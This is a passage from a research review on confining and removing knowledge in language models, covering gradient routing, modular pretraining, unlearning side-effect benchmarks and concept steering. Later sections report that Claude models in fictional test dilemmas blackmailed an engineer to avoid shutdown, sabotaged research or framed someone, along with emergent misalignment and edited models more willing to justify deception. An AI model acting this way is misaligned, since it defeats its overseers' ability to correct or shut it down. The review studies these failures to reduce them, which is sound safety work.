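An editing method has to work with whatever overlap training left between a model's concepts. Developers can instead decide during training where each kind of knowledge goes, so that they can later switch it off without searching for it. They usually do this by reserving a set of weights, called a module, for one domain such as biology. Most of this work separates whole domains, so its results apply more to deleting knowledge than to correcting a single fact.

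### Routing what a network learns

In ordinary training, almost every example can change almost every weight. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) restricts which weights each example can change. The model processes each example as usual, but a mask blocks the gradients, the signals that determine how each weight should change, from reaching parts of the network that the example shouldn't affect. If biology text can change only the biology module, biology knowledge should end up there, and deleting the module should remove it.

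In one test, Cloud and colleagues trained a small transformer on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories about trees and forests, which made up a fifth of the total. They routed the typical words of these stories to 64 extra neurons in each of five layers, then deleted those neurons. This also made the model worse at other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of text they had routed. Given an opening unrelated to trees, the model wrote that "they found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy".

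Cloud and colleagues found the same problem in a larger model, with 0.7 billion parameters, after routing 20 virology terms to a small group of neurons. Deleting those neurons raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. A little more training on web text repaired most of this damage. After they also retrained the model on two virology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original on virology text, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

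### Absorption of unlabelled text

Routing depends on labels, and nobody can label every relevant passage in a large training set. If a developer filters out biology text but misses some, the whole network can learn from what remains. With routing, much of what the model learns from unlabelled biology text still ends up in the biology module, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

They suggest that labelled examples first create useful neurons in the module. When the network sees an unlabelled text on the same subject, these neurons are active and already predict part of it, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from. This only works if the module is running on that text. Absorption didn't occur in DEMix, an older design in which each domain has its own subnetwork and only one runs on a given text.

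Absorption can also spread further than a developer wants. Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to one of the numbers in a model's hidden state. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included "Oregon", "Colorado" and "Texas", which they had never routed. This spillover helps if the aim is to isolate a broad subject with a few labels, but it is a problem if the aim is to change only California.

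### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reduced the damage with a variant called selective gradient masking. The original method blocked gradients at the neurons' outputs, so earlier layers also lost gradients they needed. The new method computes all gradients normally, then discards the changes to weights outside the module. It also switches the module off on some of the other text, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.

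Absorption was strong in a test on English and Spanish stories, where Spanish was the knowledge to remove. When a fifth of the Spanish text was unlabelled, the network outside the module learned as much from 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from about 965,000, less than 1% as many. Shilov and colleagues also measured the gradients and found that unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed the module's weights, as the explanation predicts.

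Their main test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the domain to remove. The module had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons in each layer. They measured the loss in training efficiency as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means that an ordinary model would reach the same loss with 38% less training.

| Method | General knowledge | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Biology |
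|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, module deleted | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Filtering out biology | −10% | 7% | about 95% |
| Filtering out biology and the neighbouring subjects | −15% | 67% | about 95% |

The filtered models did better on general knowledge because they used the saved compute to train on more general text. Masking reduced general knowledge only a little, but it did much more damage in neighbouring subjects, which share a lot with biology. Some of the 38% penalty on medical articles is intended, since those articles contain biology too, and the loss on a whole article can't separate the biology from the medicine.

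The module also learned its own subject badly. Before deletion, the full model had an 85% penalty on biology, probably because biology articles could train only a small fraction of the weights. A looser version used a larger module and let biology text change some shared weights too. This cut the penalty before deletion to 30% and made removal only somewhat weaker, with an 88% penalty after deletion.

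Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested whether this kind of training reduces the side effects of later changes. They trained six models, using masking for between 0% and 100% of the training steps, and left the modules in place. They then removed biology knowledge with three standard methods that used no information about the modules. For the same amount of forgetting, the most separated models lost about a quarter as much other knowledge as the ordinary model under two of the methods. Under the third, the ordinary model lost about 1.3 times as much as the most separated models, a difference within the margin of error.

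This is some of the best evidence that overlap causes spillover, because the data and removal methods were the same for every model. Masking may have changed other properties of the models, though. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model against its own starting point, so their comparison leaves out any harm the separation did during training.

### A module for every domain

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several domains at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), is meant to produce one model that a developer can configure for different users, for example by switching virology knowledge on for a vetted laboratory and off for everyone else.

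Every MLP layer has a large core, which always runs, and one small module for each special domain. The layer adds up their outputs:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the core, the other E's are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. Training follows two rules:

- On text from a special domain, the core and that domain's module run. The module always learns from the text, but the shared weights, which include the core and the attention layers, learn from it only with probability s.
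- On general text, the core runs and learns. With probability r, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the core gets used to working with modules on or off.

In the main experiment, s was 0.5 and r was 0.2. The model had 800 million parameters and trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. It also trained on about 40 million tokens from each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp.

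Roland and colleagues score each model by its compute ratio, which compares it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. If the ordinary model trains for 10,000 steps and another model ends with the loss the ordinary one had reached at step 6,000, the other model's compute ratio is 0.6. Ideally, the ratio would be at least 1 on everything the developer wants to keep and 0 on everything else.

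On general text, the 800-million-parameter GRAM model did nearly as well as the all-data model. It also roughly matched models trained on filtered data, both on the domains it kept and on those it lost. Filtering needed five separate training runs to produce the same five configurations. The paper gives exact scores for a smaller experiment, with 26 million parameters and four topics of children's stories as the special domains:

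| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The scores for removed topics stay far above 0 because a model can learn most of the language in a story about aliens from other stories. LoRA here means training a model on general text, freezing it, then training a small set of add-on weights for each topic.

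DEMix did badly because it has no shared core. Each module has to learn basic language for itself, here from a small part of the data. Kumar and colleagues had worried that dividing a network into experts would make it learn the same things several times, which clearly happened here. GRAM avoids most of this repetition because it separates only part of the network.

Roland and colleagues also trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping only virology among the special domains. At every size, GRAM's results were close to those of filtering, both on general text and on the removed domains. The compute ratio on the removed domains fell as the models grew, although Roland and colleagues note that larger models still predict those domains better in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, hasn't applied the method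 to its production models.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score was unexpectedly high. Roland and colleagues traced this to a change in how the training code combined gradients from different batches. In a single check at 200 million parameters, the same change raised GRAM's score on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and on general text from 0.94 to 0.99, but barely affected its score on removed domains. Some of the apparent performance loss from separation at smaller sizes may therefore have come from the implementation.

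GRAM's clearest advantage over filtering appeared when half of the training text had no labels. Its compute ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, though it did slightly worse on general text (0.96 compared with 0.99). Absorption is the likely reason for the advantage, but Roland and colleagues haven't tested this directly.

### The price of stricter isolation

GRAM makes it possible to vary the amount of separation and measure what happens. Roland and colleagues did this in the story experiment by changing s, the probability that the shared weights learn from a special topic:

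| Value of s | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strictest isolation) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 (no isolation of the shared weights) | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Strict isolation made the model worse at everything it was supposed to keep. When the shared weights also learned from the special topics, the model improved even on general stories and did slightly better on the kept topics than the all-data model. This fits the earlier finding that networks learn faster when tasks share representations.

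Running a module can also lower the score on text unrelated to the module's topic. When the core never trained with modules running (r = 0), it scored 0.98 on general stories with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When a module ran on every batch (r = 1), the core came to depend on having one, and its score with all modules off fell to 0.79. Middle values of r gave about 0.93 whether one module was on or all were off.

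These experiments show a trade-off between isolation and the quality of what the model learns. But they measure how well a model predicts familiar kinds of text, not how well it handles new combinations of concepts.

### Modules that coexist and modules that combine

The closest test of recombination ran several modules at once. With all four on, the 800-million-parameter GRAM model predicted virology text about as well as with the virology module alone. LoRA got worse in every domain when all of its add-ons ran together. GRAM's result is somewhat surprising, because in this experiment it never trained with more than one module on. Roland and colleagues say they don't know why it does better.

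Their summary calls this evidence about "novel combinations of capabilities". The combination of four modules is new, but predicting virology text requires only one of them, as long as the other three don't interfere. The test therefore shows that modules can coexist, and a developer could choose any of 16 configurations from a single training run.

A test of recombination would need a task that no single module can support, such as writing a Lisp program that simulates a virus spreading from cell to cell. The evaluations Roland and colleagues report all measure loss on one domain at a time, so none of them tests recombination.

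There are reasons to expect either result. The virology module learned to work with the core, and nothing in training required it to represent viruses in a form that the Lisp module could use. Models often fail in a similar way with edited facts, which they can state but can't reason with. But all the modules read from and add to the same hidden state, and the shared weights learned from half of the special-domain batches, so those weights may have learned common representations that let the modules work together.

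A fairly small experiment could settle this. Researchers could test GRAM models trained with different values of s, with both modules on, on two-domain tasks that the all-data model can solve. If the composition-specific loss, which excludes failures caused by missing knowledge, grew as s fell, that would be direct evidence that separation makes recombination worse.

### Expert groups and nearly perpendicular features

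In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) separated knowledge by subject without using subject labels. Their model is a mixture of experts. Each expert layer has 128 small subnetworks, called experts, and eight of them run for each token. In a standard mixture of experts, the tokens of one document use many different experts, which tend to specialize in things like prepositions or proper names. EMO restricts all the tokens in a document to the same subset of experts. Because a document usually stays on one subject, the experts form groups for subjects such as health or US politics.

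Wang and colleagues then kept only the experts most relevant to each subject in the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU:

| Experts kept | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| 32 | 30.8% | 41.4% |
| 16 | 24.6% | 39.9% |

With 16 experts, the standard model does no better than guessing, while EMO loses only about three percentage points. The full EMO model scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than a standard one on four of the five groups of tests, although the EMO paper describes the two as matching. Training for separation therefore probably lowers performance slightly.

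These results show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but the other experts could hold copies of the same knowledge. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups to remove unwanted knowledge, but to test this they would have to delete a group and see what the remaining experts can still do. They did fine-tune 32 experts separately and put them back into the full model, which improved but didn't do as well as the 32 experts alone.

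Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, worked at the level of single concepts. They inserted a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few learned features, into the middle of the language model Gemma 2 2B. They penalized overlap between the directions of these features, then fine-tuned the rest of the model. Their theory gives an upper bound on how much changing one feature can distort the output, and this bound falls as the average squared cosine between features decreases.

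The overlap can't reach zero, because the autoencoder has 65,536 features and the hidden state has only 2,304 dimensions. The lowest possible average squared cosine is

(65,536 − 2,304) / (2,304 × 65,535) ≈ 0.0004

The typical cosine between two features is about 0.02, so changing one has a tiny effect on any other. Only 20 features are active at a time, so the total disturbance can stay small. Superposition therefore allows nearly isolated changes, as long as few concepts are active together.

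On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the penalty caused no significant loss of accuracy at any of three strengths. The baseline model had the same autoencoder without the penalty, so the comparison doesn't measure any accuracy lost by inserting the autoencoder. Miller and colleagues report that the penalty made changes to single features more isolated. In their example, they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua" in a problem about writing letters. The model wrote about Aquaman and still got the right answer, 624 pages. This is encouraging because the new concept had to fit into a chain of reasoning, but the name plays no part in the arithmetic, so changing a quantity or a relation would be a harder test.

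### When separation is worth its cost

Whether modules help may depend on the dimensionality of a network's representations. *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (2026) compares a recurrent network divided by task with an undivided one, as each learns task A, then task B, then A again. Dividing the network made little difference to its performance or internal structure when the representations were high-dimensional, but much more when they were low-dimensional. A likely reason is that directions in a high-dimensional space tend to be nearly perpendicular, so different tasks rarely interfere even in an undivided network.

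In the low-dimensional case, the divided network used overlapping sets of directions for similar tasks and separate sets for dissimilar ones. That is a better pattern for an editable network than complete separation, because similar tasks benefit more from sharing directions.

What a network loses when it is trained to separate concepts also depends on the data. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) studies networks whose neurons can't have negative activity and use energy when active. The paper derives when giving each variable its own neurons uses the least energy.

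Let x and y be two variables that each range from −1 to 1 and average zero. A separate code uses the neurons x + 1 and y + 1, where the added constants keep the activity from going below zero. A mixed code uses (x + y)/√2 + c and (x − y)/√2 + c. Both codes contain the same information. If energy is the average squared activity, they differ only in the squares of the constants they need:

| Combinations of x and y in the data | Separate code | Mixed code |
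|---|---|---|
| All of them | 2 | 4 |
| Only those where the sizes of x and y add up to at most 1 | 2 | 1 |

If all combinations of x and y occur, the separate code uses less activity than the mixed code, so a penalty on activity should favour it. If x and y are never extreme together, the mixed code uses less, and forcing the network to separate them increases activity. This is a problem for recombination, because the network may later have to generalize to the missing combinations. The calculation applies only loosely to transformers, whose hidden states can be negative, but it suggests that more varied training data could reduce the extra activity that separation requires.

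### Knowledge that can't be routed apart

The most serious objection to all these methods is that some capabilities rely on the same knowledge. Cloud and colleagues found a simple case of this in encoders they trained to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. They then trained a new decoder to reconstruct all ten digits from half of those numbers. The decoder's error on a digit should be high if that half held no information about it.

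| How the encoder was trained | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| On all digits | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| On 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| On all digits, with 0–4 routed to the other half | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The same routing, with a penalty on activity | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| On 5–9 only, with a penalty on activity | 0.27 | 0.11 |

An encoder that had never seen the digits 0 to 4 encoded them as well as one trained on all ten, presumably because all digits share similar strokes. Filtering those digits out of the training data therefore didn't remove the ability to encode them, and neither did routing alone. Separation required a strong penalty for encoding unneeded information. Cloud and colleagues call this separation "unnatural" and say that clean results depended on the specific settings.

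Dangerous knowledge may be similar, because much of what someone would need to know to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. A model trained without any text about weapons might still work out a good deal from biology textbooks. A filter broad enough to prevent this would make the model useless for biology. Cloud and colleagues argue that routing could isolate a smaller set of essential skills, but they accept that removing one capability may necessarily harm others that depend on it. Roland and colleagues say that clean separation may be impossible by any method when capabilities overlap heavily.

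The better a model is at compositional generalization, the more of a deleted domain it may be able to reconstruct from what it still knows. GRAM's falling compute ratios on removed domains don't rule this out, because predicting the text of virology papers depends heavily on specific facts and terms. A model could predict that text badly and still derive some of the papers' conclusions.

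## What removing or changing a concept for safety does to reasoning

Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues point out in *RippleBench* (2025) that a model may rebuild deleted knowledge from what it still knows, so a thorough removal has to delete some of that remaining knowledge too. Successful removal therefore includes some loss of reasoning, and the loss that matters is anything beyond that.

Suppose a developer removes the concept "virus" from a model and then asks it about vaccines. The model unavoidably loses the ability to explain how the measles vaccine works, because that vaccine trains the immune system to recognize a virus. But the tetanus vaccine works against a toxin made by a bacterium, so the model should still be able to explain it. If it can't, the removal has caused spillover.

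Developers can intervene in three ways, and each has its own necessary losses:

| Intervention | Harmless example | Loss that must follow | Loss that need not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing knowledge from the weights | The model no longer knows what viruses are | It can't say why antibiotics don't cure measles | It can't explain the tetanus vaccine |
| Suppressing a concept in the hidden states | An engineer subtracts the "virus" direction while the model answers | It can't reason about viruses, even if the prompt describes them | It confuses bacteria with fungi, because those directions overlap with "virus" |
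| Training a disposition | The model learns to send people with symptoms to a doctor | It no longer offers them a diagnosis | It won't help a pupil with homework on vaccines |

When knowledge is the target, comparing the changed model with one that never saw the removed material can separate necessary loss from spillover. Suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 vaccine questions correctly, a model trained without any text on viruses answers 70, and the changed model answers 55. Of the 35 lost answers, 20 are necessary losses and 15 are spillover. Training the comparison model is expensive, and the method slightly overstates the necessary loss because texts on viruses also teach other things.

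The other check is to put the missing knowledge in the prompt. If the model still fails, missing knowledge isn't the reason. This doesn't work for a concept that an engineer is suppressing in the hidden states, because the suppression also blocks information about it from the prompt.

### How unlearning losses fall off with distance

Most tests of unlearning use one set of questions that the model should now fail and another, often from the general exam benchmark MMLU, that it should still pass. They say little about the subjects in between. Rinberg and colleagues built RippleBench to cover these. They use "ripple effect" to mean spillover, in the broad sense of any unintended change to related knowledge, and define it as a curve:

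R(x) = average of (accuracy before − accuracy after) over all topics at distance x

They started from WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon, and extracted 584 topics, such as anthrax. For each topic, they retrieved the 1,000 most similar Wikipedia articles and had a language model write five questions about each article. After removing duplicates, they had 352,961 questions. They measured distance by the similarity between numerical summaries of the articles, or by an article's rank in the search results. For influenza B virus, the top ten articles include other flu viruses, herd immunity ranks between 250 and 500, and articles beyond 500 are unrelated.

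Rinberg and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B. With every method, accuracy fell most near the removed topics. With nearly all of them, it recovered on more distant topics, though the extent varied a lot. With ELM, which trains the model to imitate one that doesn't know the subject, accuracy recovered smoothly. GradDiff, which raises the model's error on the unwanted text and keeps it low elsewhere, caused a steep drop that persisted at all distances. So did TAR, which also trains the model to resist attempts to restore the knowledge. Two other methods left accuracy on distant topics almost unchanged.

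All eight methods started from the same model, so the overlap between its concepts can't explain why the curves differ. This suggests that much of the damage far from the target was avoidable. However, the methods that caused more forgetting near the target also tended to do more damage far from it. A fair comparison would stop each method at the same amount of forgetting, and some of GradDiff's extra damage might then disappear.

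Rinberg and colleagues attribute the curve to the method rather than the model, because ELM produced nearly identical curves on four model families (Llama, Mistral, Zephyr and Yi), with the same drop near the target and the same rate of recovery. They repeated the comparison on two of the families with RMU, which disturbs the hidden states that the unwanted text produces. This is good evidence that a method's curve stays similar across models, but it doesn't show that the models' representations are irrelevant. All four families learned from similar text and may represent biology in similar ways, in which case the same method would do the same damage in each.

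The curve also doesn't distinguish necessary loss from spillover, because the similarity between two articles is a poor measure of whether one subject depends on the other. The two articles most similar to "Agent Orange" are about an album of that name and a food dye. Herd immunity, which makes little sense without the idea of infection, is hundreds of places away from influenza B in the similarity ranking.

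Accuracy fell much more on the original WMDP questions than on new questions about the nearest topics. Rinberg and colleagues conclude that current methods suppress particular phrasings and leave the underlying concept mostly intact. That may be right, but removing only the dangerous knowledge could produce the same gap. For example, the articles nearest to "2001 anthrax attacks" include one on Bruce Ivins, a person connected with the case. A model could lose every dangerous detail about anthrax and still know who he was.

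The questions are also flawed because the correct answer is C in 44% of them and A in only 10%. A model that always chose C would therefore look much better informed than one that always chose A. Rinberg and colleagues reply that this doesn't affect comparisons, since every model answers the same questions. That holds only if unlearning doesn't change which letter a model picks when it guesses.

RippleBench's main limit for studying reasoning is that every question asks about facts from a single article, so it measures only recall at a distance from the removed concept. The curve would stay flat if a model kept all its facts about immunity and about bacteria but lost the ability to combine them.

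### Facts that the prompt supplies

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can use unlearned knowledge when the prompt supplies it. It used TOFU, a benchmark in which a model learns about invented authors and then forgets some of them. The researchers applied six unlearning methods to Gemma 2B and Qwen3-8B, then asked about the forgotten authors with and without the answer in the prompt.

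Many of the unlearned models couldn't use an answer given in the prompt. On Gemma, performance with the answer in the prompt fell by 15.5% to 100%, depending on the method. In one example, the prompt explained how an author worked his native Kuwait into his French writing. The model still answered incorrectly after five of the six methods, and after RMU it only repeated the syllable "den".

Peng and colleagues then showed that the model didn't have to lose this ability. Most unlearning methods minimize a loss with two parts, one for forgetting and one for keeping everything else. They added a third:

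L = −λ₁L_forget + λ₂L_retain + λ₃D

L_forget and L_retain are the model's errors on the material to forget and to keep. D is the difference between the unlearned and original models' answers when the prompt contains the forgotten fact, and each λ weights its term. Adding D raised the average score across three methods from 0.54 to 0.98 out of 1 on Gemma and from 0.62 to 0.97 on Qwen. For RMU, the score rose from below 0.05 to 0.99 on Gemma and 0.97 on Qwen. Recall without the fact in the prompt changed by only two or three percentage points, and knowledge of other subjects hardly changed.

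This is the clearest case of a loss that seemed to result from removal but was actually spillover. However, it tests only an easy use of the fact, because the model just has to restate an answer given in the prompt. A harder test would supply one fact about an author the model has forgotten and ask a question that requires combining it with something the model still knows.

Whether a developer wants this ability back depends on why the material was removed. Peng and colleagues consider private records and copyrighted books, which a user may legitimately paste into a prompt. But if the removed subject is how to make a virus more infectious, the developer may want the model to be unable to use a pasted article.

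### Chains of reasoning after a removal

Some researchers test unlearning with multi-hop questions. *Breaking Chains* (2024) examines whether removing a fact also stops a model from using it in a longer chain of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing benchmarks mainly test single facts and that newer multi-hop ones focus on simple chains. It adds other logical structures, and attacks meant to recover the removed knowledge.

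These tests check whether a model can still use a fact it was meant to forget. If a model has forgotten that Lena is a citizen of Japan but still names the emperor as her head of state, the removal was incomplete, so a wrong answer counts as a success. Measuring whether removal harms other reasoning requires questions about chains that don't pass through the removed fact. For example, a model that has forgotten Lena's citizenship should still know who is married to the performer of *Imagine*. The composition-specific loss on such chains would show whether unlearning damages the ability to combine facts or only erases some of them.

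It is becoming harder to see when a model reasons its way to a removed conclusion. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps. A model with that ability could reach a removed conclusion without any sign of it in the text, so tests of removal need to cover questions the model answers immediately as well as those it answers with written reasoning.

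### Side effects that nobody planned to test

Benchmarks can only detect the kinds of damage they were designed to test for. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a method intended to find other side effects. The original and the changed model answer the same prompts, which are grouped by similarity. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ. A second language model then uses this description to judge which of the two wrote each of a set of new answers. A description counts only if these judgments are more accurate than guessing, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

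One case was Llama 3 8B after ten ROME edits. On prompts about personality and values, 41 of 135 descriptions passed the test on average, compared with 37 of 50 on prompts that begin a description of a person or other subject. The edited model often drifted to the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union. It tended to describe entertainers as political figures, probably because some edits concerned places such as Tirana, the capital of Albania. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception. Its results barely changed on a conventional test of the same personality traits, which measures only the model's preference for "yes" or "no".

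None of this follows from ten facts about the world, so it is spillover, and it affected the model's apparent values as well as its knowledge. But Pope and colleagues validated only the individual descriptions. A language model summarized those descriptions into the broader themes, including the drift in values. They also didn't test later editing methods, which do less damage than ROME.

Unlearning had much milder effects. The model tested was a version of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. No description passed on the personality prompts, and 10 of 50 passed on the prompts about people and other subjects. On the latter prompts, the model left blanks, gave people the wrong roles or answered vaguely more often than the original. Even with the best description, one answer from each model was enough to tell them apart only 64% of the time, compared with 50%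 for guessing.

### What makes a concept steerable

Steering means suppressing or strengthening a concept in a model's hidden states. The usual way to find a concept's direction is to collect pairs of texts that do and don't express the concept, and take the average difference between their hidden states. This works much better for some concepts than for others.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, looked for a way to predict which. They used 38 datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety, and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

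SNR = |μ|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here μ is the average difference between the two groups of hidden states, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances within each group. If μ has length 2 and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/2, or 2. If each group's variance is 8, the ratio falls to 0.25. Across models, datasets and layers, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's preference between two answers, so it accounts for a little over half of the variation in that shift.

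To find out why, they built artificial hidden states from known, overlapping directions. The ratio rose with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one (a rank correlation of 0.91), but it had almost no relation to the largest overlap between any two directions (−0.01). Steering therefore seems to depend more on finding the right direction than on how much the directions overlap. This fits the finding by Barin-Pacela and colleagues that sparse autoencoders fail on new combinations mainly because they learn the wrong directions. However, the test of overlap is weak because the two directions that overlap most may be unrelated to the concept in question.

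A concept can be steerable without being individually editable. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured whether steering changed the target behaviour, but not whether it disturbed anything else. They cite earlier work in which steering made models less fluent on unrelated tasks. Their results are also correlations, so they don't show that separating the two groups of hidden states would make a concept easier to steer.

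Steering can also miss its target because a model stores a concept more than once. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two internal features of a Claude model that both respond to the colour green in similar texts. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "What is the color of grass?" from green to red. Suppressing the second left that answer unchanged but changed the answer to "What is the hex value of green?" from the code for green to the code for blue. Anthropic traced the difference to the first feature feeding into colour names and the second into numerical colour codes.

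This is copying by use, which helps an engineer who wants to change only one of the uses. It is mostly a problem for safety, because a developer who suppresses one copy of a dangerous concept may leave another working. Anthropic found a similar pattern in features related to desperation. Strengthening one led Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail someone in a fictional test, while strengthening the other candidates had no effect. These are informal results from a few prompts, and the tool that finds the features may itself split one concept into several.

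### Narrow training with wide effects

Sometimes a single internal pattern controls behaviour in many settings. OpenAI studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on wrong answers in one narrow area, such as insecure computer code, makes it behave badly in many others. It found a pattern in the model's activity that grows stronger when the bad behaviour appears. Strengthening this pattern made the model less aligned, and weakening it made the model more aligned. The model reuses one representation across many kinds of question, which explains why narrow training had such broad effects and why a single change could reverse them.

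In 2025, Casademunt and colleagues proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes the directions of chosen concepts from a model's hidden states during fine-tuning so that the new behaviour can't come to rely on them. The removal stops after fine-tuning, and the rest of the model can use those concepts again.

Removing a concept only during fine-tuning should, in principle, harm reasoning less than suppressing it permanently. If a developer fine-tuned a model on medical questions with "virus" removed, the model could still learn a better way to answer questions about broken bones, and later talk about viruses as before. It would necessarily fail to learn anything new that depends on viruses. The removal would also interfere with other learning if the removed direction overlapped with a concept that learning needed, such as "infection". A test of the method should include questions that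 combine the new skill with the removed concept, because the model never practised that combination during fine-tuning.

### Training a disposition by example or by reasons

Changing how a model tends to behave raises the opposite worry, that the change won't spread far enough. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, worked on a failure of Anthropic's Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of data and measured how often it still misbehaved:

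| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

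The data in the second and third rows use the same kind of dilemma and show the same good behaviour, so the drop from 15% to 3% is fairly direct evidence that the reasons matter. The advice data did as well as the largest set with about 1/28 as much text, even though the AI never faces a dilemma itself in that data.

The difference was larger outside the test. Training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best in them. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave, cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, though few of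 the documents resembled the test.

Including reasons in the training data may not fully explain the audit results. The largest set of dilemmas appears to have included reasoning about values too, yet it did worse on the audits than the advice data. The advice data was also less like the test, so the model had less chance to learn a rule that fits only stories like the test's. But the advice format wasn't enough by itself. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

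Other work at Anthropic gives mixed evidence on whether alignment training generalizes. Lindsey writes that it often generalizes poorly, so that attempts to shape Claude's character change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. But Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that training against specific failures can generalize. They had AI agents devise training methods for ten failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in audits with longer conversations, and on larger models, and they largely preserved general ability.

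### Localization or narrow learning

Kutasov and colleagues varied the training data, not where in the network the change went, so their experiments don't show that localization caused the poor transfer by confining good behaviour to a part of the network that the rest couldn't use. A simpler explanation is that a set of similar dilemmas fits many rules, from "act ethically" to "don't take the bait in stories like this one", and the model learned one of the narrower ones.

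Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) support this explanation in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about how an AI should behave, then gave them identical fine-tuning. Models trained on different documents could end up with different values, so how far a lesson spreads depends partly on what the model has already learned. This result concerns how narrowly or broadly a model learns, and it doesn't show whether a localized change spreads less.

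An experiment could separate the two by varying the data and the location independently. It could use a harmless disposition, such as saying so when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. One dataset would teach this only with arithmetic problems, and an equally large one would use many subjects and explain the reasons. For each dataset, one copy of the model could change any of its weights, and another only those in a small module, which gradient masking makes possible. Training would stop when all four copies did equally well on new arithmetic problems. The researchers would then test them on subjects that neither dataset covered. The two explanations predict different results, which might look like this:

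| Training | If only narrow learning matters | If only localization matters |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow data, any weights | 30% | 80% |
| Narrow data, module only | 30% | 30% |
| Broad data, any weights | 80% | 80% |
| Broad data, module only | 80% | 30% |

Narrow data and the module could both matter, in which case the copy with both should do worst. The experiment also needs a control in which training changes the same number of weights scattered across the network, because a small module might fail only because it lacks capacity. To measure any harm to reasoning, the researchers would give every copy two-hop questions that contain all the necessary information and that the original model answered correctly. If the copies with a module wrongly declined or incorrectly answered more of these questions than the copies with scattered changes, isolating the disposition would have made the model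 worse at combining facts.
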